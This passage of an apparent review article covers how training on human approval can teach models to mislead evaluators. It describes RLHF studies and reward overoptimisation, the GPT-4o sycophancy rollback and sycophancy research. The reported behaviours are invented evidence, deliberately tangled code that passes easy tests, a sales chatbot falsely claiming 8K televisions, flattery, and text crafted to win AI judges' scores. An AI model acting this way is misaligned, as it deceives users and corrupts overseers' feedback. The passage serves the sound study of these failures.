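Adding one piece of code with an obvious flaw solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives 2 points to code that seems merely valid and −8 to code that is valid but visibly flawed. A flaw must then lower the score by 10 points. The code with the missed flaw also got 2 points, but a developer who knows that the evaluator missed the flaw can correct its score to −8. The original rating was still useful, because the evaluator accurately judged the code they thought they were looking at.

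In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of everything the AI could do are weighted sums of the features that the evaluator believes they saw. The evaluator must sometimes notice each kind of problem, but they don't have to understand every case. If they never notice some kinds, prior knowledge about their values can resolve some of the ambiguity.

Developers still have to supply the features and the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal activity as the list of features, since researchers have found many human concepts there in a simple form. Developers would need one version of this model that represents what happened and another that represents what the evaluator thinks happened. They would use the second version to infer the evaluator's values from the ratings, then apply those values to the first. The belief model doesn't have to match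 the evaluator's mind exactly, as long as it can express every combination of values and ratings that the evaluator's real beliefs allow and leaves no ambiguity itself.

They have three ideas for building the version that thinks like the evaluator:

- Where the evaluator's only handicap is missing information, developers could give the model exactly what the evaluator saw.
- They could instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator. This might change only its answers and not what it represents internally.
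- They could use a copy from earlier in training, in the hope that a less capable model has the same blind spots as a person.

Lang and Forré describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper contains no experiments. This method would make a human simulator useful, because developers could use its representation of the evaluator's beliefs to interpret the ratings. A policy built from a similar model might contain the same information about the evaluator's blind spots, but exploiting them would no longer earn a reward.

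The proposal also shares a problem with the vault example. People who have recognised some thefts can teach the AI that theft is bad, even if later thefts are too clever for them to follow. But the values it learned from visible thefts will carry over to hidden ones only if it represents "the diamond is gone" in the same way in both cases. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes that worked on ordinary truths missed sycophantic lies, which is a reason to doubt that the AI's representation would be the same.

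### Separating values from mistakes

Correcting feedback this way requires a known model of the evaluator's beliefs. Developers can't infer both that model and the evaluator's values from the evaluator's behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Somebody who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be trying to lose and be very good at it. Watching more games won't show which is true, because both explanations predict the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair of a reward function (what they want) and a planner (how they turn wants into actions, including all their biases). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI can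 already predict everything the person does, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't help. Whatever the AI then does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the AI's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't work here. If a person wants R and pursues it with planner p, the same behaviour fits someone who wants the exact opposite and pursues it with p reversed. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are also at least nearly as simple as any other, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do.

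Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation of a human would be longer than these absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, but the result about opposite values doesn't depend on it.

An AI therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators tend to choose what they believe is better. This mild normative assumption rules out an evaluator who wants the opposite of everything they approve.

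Modeling an evaluator's beliefs doesn't always separate them from the evaluator's values, as the CUDA example shows. An evaluator with 50% suspicion who values a hidden failure at −6 takes 3 points off a silent log. So does one with 30% suspicion who values it at −10, and one with 60% suspicion who values it at −5, the same as a visible failure. All three would make the same choices, although the first two object to hiding errors and the third doesn't. To tell them apart, developers need information from outside the ratings. They could ask evaluators what they thought had happened, but this assumes that the answers are honest and accurate.

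### When a better human model gives a better reward

Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open how much a nearly correct human model helps once developers have made their assumptions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, for systems that learn what people want by watching them perform a task. They didn't study approval ratings, but in both cases the system uses a model of human behaviour to infer a reward.

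In the worst case, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model on exactly the actions in the data and almost no others. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely.

They also prove a more hopeful result for cases where behaviour responds smoothly to changes in reward. Roughly, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the human model. This guarantee is weaker than the one Lang and colleagues give for belief errors, because it bounds the error in the reward, not the loss in performance of a policy trained on it. In an unfavourable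 environment, a small error in the reward can make the policy behave much worse.

Hong and colleagues tested this on real people by having ten players steer a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, whose position the system had to infer from their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect flying gave poor estimates. The estimates improved steadily as the experimenters made the human model more like the players. This is direct evidence that a more accurate human model can help a system find out what people want. But the system had to infer only one number, and the theory assumed that a perfect human model would identify the reward uniquely, so it doesn't address the problem of opposite values.

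The kind of mistake in the human model matters too. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared systems that knew what type of irrationality a simulated person had with systems that assumed the person was nearly rational. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A system that doesn't know about the short sight assumes they can see both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be about as good as the distant one.

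Developers may not be able to tell whether their assumptions hold. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates their smoothness condition, and warn that anyone who relies on the guarantee there could unknowingly infer a catastrophically wrong reward.

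## Whether training on approval misleads human evaluators in practice

If the arguments so far are right, a system trained on approval can become better at getting wrong work accepted. Testing this requires tasks with known answers and people who judge the model's work from before and after training. Wen and colleagues used about 150 hours of human evaluation to test whether misleading behaviour would appear under ordinary training, when nobody had asked for it or deliberately rewarded it. A later re-examination found serious problems with one of their two tasks.

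### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Small groups of people with no time limit had already established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

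Wen and colleagues used two small models, Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model to imitate example answers, then trained it further with RLHF, and compared its outputs from before and after RLHF.

The reading task had two versions, each with its own reward model. The task-specific model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier study. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the reply they prefer.

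Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a human evaluator with a simple rule. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by writing a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

Human evaluators made the final judgements. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits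 who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

Evaluators had three minutes for the reading task. The average passage would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to skim it or search for the relevant part.

### More approval, but no more right answers

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rates before and after training are based on the same questions.

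| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% after RLHF with the task-specific reward. Their overall error rate reached 58.5% on questions with only two options, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

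Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Evaluators also worked at least as hard on the later version of the model. In the reading task they used their full three minutes for both versions. In programming they spent slightly longer on the later version's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming result is statistically the weakest of the three because it comes from only ten people.

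After RLHF, evaluators on the reading task also accepted wrong answers with complete confidence more often. Evaluators on the programming task mostly chose 75% confidence when they accepted a wrong program, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

### How the wrong answers got through

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented after RLHF was more convincing. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, the earlier version supported a wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers saving money. The later version supported the same answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

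RLHF also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After RLHF, it stuck to one answer and its reasoning errors were subtler. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even evaluators who checked the quotation could be fooled.

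Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF, many passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one problem, the earlier program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the later one only 32.6%. The earlier program had a clear structure, and evaluators saw that it didn't handle one of the conditions. The later program was so tangled that they fell back on writing tests, and it passed all three they wrote.

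After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to read. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Evaluators who are short of time tend to rely on clues such as fluency and structure. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small qualitative study of people rating chatbot answers, found that raters relied on these clues more as the tasks got denser, and that they failed to catch wrong answers that were well formed.

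The programming model did well on the evaluators' tests, which it never saw during training. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to predict the tests people write. But a program selected in training for passing two easy tests will often pass other easy tests too, whether or not the model has learned anything about people. The study did not directly measure how well either model understood its evaluators, so it is evidence about approval-seeking only in the broad sense.

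### A lie detector that found nothing

If people can't see the errors, a probe of the model's internal activity might still detect them. Earlier researchers had used one on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They gave a model two short texts, one in which an assistant answered yes when asked whether it was a helpful AI and one in which it answered no, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They then measured how far the model's activity pointed in the direction of that difference as it wrote a program. The probe scored 99.3%, where 100% means that it always ranks a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one, and 50% is guessing.

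Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model and improved the probe by training a small neural network on the model's internal activity. The best result they found across many settings was still not much better than guessing. They conclude that methods that catch deliberately trained deception may miss deception that arises by accident.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the probe may have had nothing to find. A sleeper agent has learned to write flawed code under a particular condition, so its network must distinguish that condition from others. A small model that gets a hard problem wrong may not represent its answer as wrong. In the vault example, however, the system does represent the theft. The failed probe is a good reason not to trust success on sleeper agents, but it doesn't show that the model was hiding an error it had detected.

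### Training on correctness instead

RLHF might have made the models more convincing regardless of the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a reward based on correctness. In the reading task, a model received the reward only if it chose the right answer, and in the programming task, only if its code passed every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

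Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards. So most of the effect depended on what the training rewarded, rather than on reinforcement learning alone.

The reading task supports this conclusion less well than the other task. Its correctness reward didn't depend on the argument, so the model had no incentive to argue better. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". Switching to the correctness reward therefore made the reward more accurate and removed credit for persuasion at the same time.

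The programming comparison is better controlled, because both rewards came from running tests and differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. When programs had to pass the full set, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

The programming task is also the study's closest test of whether predicting evaluators well does harm. Wen and colleagues measured how closely each reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The reward for two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness and 0.63 between one evaluator and another. So the reward that taught the model to mislead evaluators was also the one that better predicted their verdicts. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's point about predictable errors, but a single comparison between two rewards can't establish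 a general rule.

### What the model and its reward could see

Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, planned to build on the experiment but became suspicious when they ran its code. Their retrained reading models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of answers. They describe what they found in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

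The human evaluators had the passage, but both reward models scored answers using only the question, the two options and the argument. The models could learn what a convincing argument looks like, but they couldn't check quotations or claims against the passage. This is consistent with the list of training data that Wen and colleagues published, which doesn't include the passage among the reward models' inputs.

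During training, the model received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that they lacked enough information to settle 86–88% of the questions. The model could therefore usually do little but guess. Its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

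This makes the invented evidence in the reading results less surprising, because a model that hasn't seen the relevant part of a passage can't quote it. A reward model without the passage also couldn't have penalised the inventions.

The re-examiners then fixed the general-reward version of the set-up. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy and reward both rose during RLHF, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%.

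In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but again removed most of the passage. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the passage mattered. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it didn't. Chandna and colleagues attribute the earlier fall entirely to the missing information. This run suggests otherwise, because the information was missing here too. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some of the difference, but the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which.

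Another puzzle in their account is that the reading model became more accurate when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could still have learned, perhaps from the minority of questions it had enough information to answer or from clues in the wording of the options.

Wen and colleagues told the re-examiners that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators are short of time and information too. That is a reasonable justification for limiting what the reward model saw, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, although a person, unlike the reward model, could search the passage for a quotation. It is a weaker justification for limiting what the model in training saw, because developers normally want an assistant to see the document it is answering questions about, and the paper presents its training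 as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the two reading set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. Suppose evaluators accepted 70% of them, as they did after RLHF in the original study. The repaired model is wrong 28 times in 100, so evaluators would accept about 20 wrong answers. Before RLHF, the model was wrong 51 times in 100, and evaluators would accept about 24 of those answers at the original study's pre-RLHF rate of 47%. A model can become much more convincing when it is wrong and still mislead people less often overall, if it makes errors rarely enough.

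The programming task has milder versions of the same faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But the two-test reward directly explains why wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests, and these faults don't. The programming results are therefore more trustworthy than the reading results, which mainly show how a model behaves when it has to guess and the reward doesn't distinguish guesses from informed answers.

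The re-examiners accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. Its models are also old and small by current standards, and Wen and colleagues didn't test more skilled evaluators or ask for judgments more detailed than right or wrong.

### A sales assistant that knows the facts

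In another experiment, reported in *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers. The chatbot saw a table of three products with their prices and features, so ignorance of the facts can't explain the results. The customer couldn't see the table and had to ask the chatbot about the products, then decide what to buy and rate the service.

The experiment measures how well the customer actually did. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. A customer who buys a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

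When the rating came straight after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily during RLHF while their true score fell until it was negative, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions available had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did.

Liang and colleagues trace this to the timing of the feedback. A rating at the end of a conversation depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. To fix this, they simulate the purchase and show the evaluator its outcome before asking for a rating. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. With this delayed feedback, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the trained model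 told the customer that none of the televisions was suitable.

A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the shoppers and evaluators in training, so the decline shows a chatbot learning to mislead an AI standing in for a person. Liang and colleagues also ran a study with real people, who got better results from the chatbot trained with delayed feedback and were more satisfied with it.

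*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements).

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

User approval also affects products that hundreds of millions of people use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

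OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose a candid reply gets 8 points from the main reward and 4 from users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total weight, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The switch comes at about 29%, even though the replies and users' preferences stay the same.

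Approval misled the developers as well, who had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on such approval to check the result. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later said this was the wrong call.

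OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the remedy that Liang and colleagues tested, although satisfaction months later is still a form of approval. OpenAI also decided to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

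The incident is good evidence that feedback from real users can push a widely used model towards flattery. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The flattery was also not well hidden, since a few testers sensed something was wrong before the launch and the company recognised the problem within two days of it. The errors in the programming task are more worrying because people who looked for them still missed them.

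### How people rate a model that takes their side

Sycophancy is common well beyond that one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It measured how often a model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear side.

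In the headline result, models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, so the gap is larger than "49% more often" suggests. On general advice questions, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time, while models endorsed it about 87% of the time on average, a difference of 48 points.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

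The study didn't compare models before and after training, so these figures don't show that training on approval caused the sycophancy. However, its experiments with 2,405 people show what such training would probably reward. About two-thirds of the participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other.

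Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiments with AI advice, they were 13% more willing to ask the endorsing model for advice again, and they trusted its competence and integrity more. Some described it as objective or honest when it had merely agreed with them.

Participants who got an endorsing reply also became more convinced that they were right, by 43–62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect on their judgement, and neither did telling participants that the advice came from an AI.

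The imagined conflicts test the gap between approval and correctness better than the real ones, because the community had judged the participant to be at fault in the imagined conflicts. In the real conflicts nobody had established who was right, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so they compare endorsement with criticism and don't show how people would rate a reply that laid out both sides. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. All the participants were in the United States, and people in other cultures may respond differently.

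Ratings from ordinary use give similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

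This is only a correlation, and people who ask for help with a painful relationship may be more likely to give a thumbs-up than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet, whatever the quality of the reply. To look at the replies themselves, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user.

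Users sometimes changed their minds after acting on the advice. In about 50 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many came back with regrets such as "I should have listened to my own intuition." A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded their approval but not their later regret. People who came to believe in a conspiracy theory that Claude had validated mostly expressed no regret, so even a later rating might not have revealed the harm.

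## Whether a more accurate reward model reduces or deepens the problem

When a reward model prefers a bad reply, the natural fix is to train a more accurate one, with more comparisons or a larger network. The new model's scores will match the evaluators' judgements more closely, but the evaluators will be as easy to fool as before, so their approval will be no better a guide to which replies are correct.

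Suppose a policy can answer a question in three ways, with these invented ratings out of 10:

| Answer | True value | Evaluator's rating | Crude reward model's score | Accurate reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct but plain | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Nonsense full of technical terms | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Training against the crude reward model produces nonsense that the developers will notice as soon as they read it, while training against the accurate one produces the convincing wrong answer, which they may never notice. But if the evaluator could spot the mistake and rated that answer 2, the accurate reward model would also give it a 2, and training would favour the correct answer. So better accuracy helps where evaluators judge well, but it can replace an obvious failure with a hidden one where they judge badly.

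### Scores that rise while quality falls

Early experiments mostly concerned the gap between human judgements and the reward model's scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They optimised several policies against one reward model, letting some drift further from the starting model than others. People then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors.

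Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further gains while people liked the summaries less, and eventually it scored summaries higher when people liked them less. This is overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score on a proxy but worsens what the proxy is meant to measure.

The overoptimised summaries were absurd. A summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of unrelated posts about a landlord, a roommate and a work computer had similar misspellings and ended with the same plea for help. Nobody who read these summaries would have approved of them, so a reward model that predicted human judgments better would have scored them low.

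Stiennon and colleagues also describe an earlier project whose labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues dealt with this by improving the evaluators with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

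### How much a better reward model helps

Human comparisons are too expensive for mapping overoptimisation in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each small model and measured how the gold score changed.

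They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gain in the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

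α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce it. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles both the height of the best-of-n peak and its distance from the start. This is good evidence that a better reward model allows more optimisation before quality falls, although the formula still predicts that it eventually will.

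Random errors alone wouldn't cause that decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

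The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of drift. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, which measures how far a policy exploits the reward model, was also nearly the same. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may break down once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model.

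More comparisons help too, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the gain for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the allowed divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) sets the limit. If developers allow a lot of divergence but have few comparisons, the extra divergence gains them nothing and risks overoptimisation.

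Aouad and colleagues then repeated the earlier kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Doubling √(ln M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected among ready-made answers instead of training a policy, and they haven't tested the law on human preferences.

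Some evidence from full training runs suggests that larger reward models reduce crude exploits. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The largest reward model also produced the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge.

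A reward model's accuracy on a standard test poorly predicts how well training will go, though. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured how often each reward model ranked answers correctly and how much the language model's true reward rose in training. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

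Errors in a reward model differ in their effects on training. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives has little influence, and some errors help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, it can keep giving that answer for a long time when trained with the correct rewards. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 leads the policy to the best answer sooner.

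All of these experiments except the one on Reddit summaries used an AI model's scores as the standard for a good answer. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since it leaves out cases where the evaluator's choice doesn't match what people really want, and they give the robot hand as an example. Their curves show that a better reward model helps to satisfy the evaluator, but they can't show whether satisfying the evaluator is good.

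### When a closer imitation also copies the evaluator's weaknesses

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran into this problem while looking for a better kind of reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the evaluator, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges to supply the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

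Some judges learned to output a score directly, while others learned to reason in writing before scoring. The reasoning judges first imitated the evaluator's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching the evaluator's scores.

When judges gave a score directly, most policies ended up with the top score from their judge, while the evaluator's rating of them rose at first and then dropped sharply. Larger judges delayed the drop and led to a higher peak, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the drop.

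With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the evaluator's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. This was a success by the standard of the earlier experiments, because the policies scored well with both the judge and the evaluator.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs and found that the policy wrote text that persuaded AI judges to give it a high score, instead of doing what the user had asked. A policy based on Llama 3.1 did this consistently across the 100 or so examples they checked. The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, already had instructions to look for answers crafted to win high scores and to rate them very poorly. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave these answers high scores.

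The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy, with only 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, reached 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The policies based on the other two models didn't do as well on the benchmark.

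The agreement figures don't support the conclusion that the reasoning judges caused this by predicting the evaluator more accurately. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the evaluator and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the evaluator | Evaluator's final opinion of the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, score only, with the evaluator's checklist for each prompt | 89.7 | Poor |
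| 4B, reasoning learned without the evaluator's examples | 85.1 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the evaluator's examples | 86.0 | Poor |
| 4B, taught from the evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, taught from the evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The clearest comparison is between the two 4B reasoning judges, which started from the same model and differed by less than a point in agreement. Only the one that had learned from the evaluator's reasoning led to policies that the evaluator rated highly. The judge with the highest agreement of all did not lead to such policies. An 8B judge that learned from samples of the evaluator's reasoning averaging about 43 tokens led to much worse overoptimisation than one that learned from samples of nearly 1,000 tokens.

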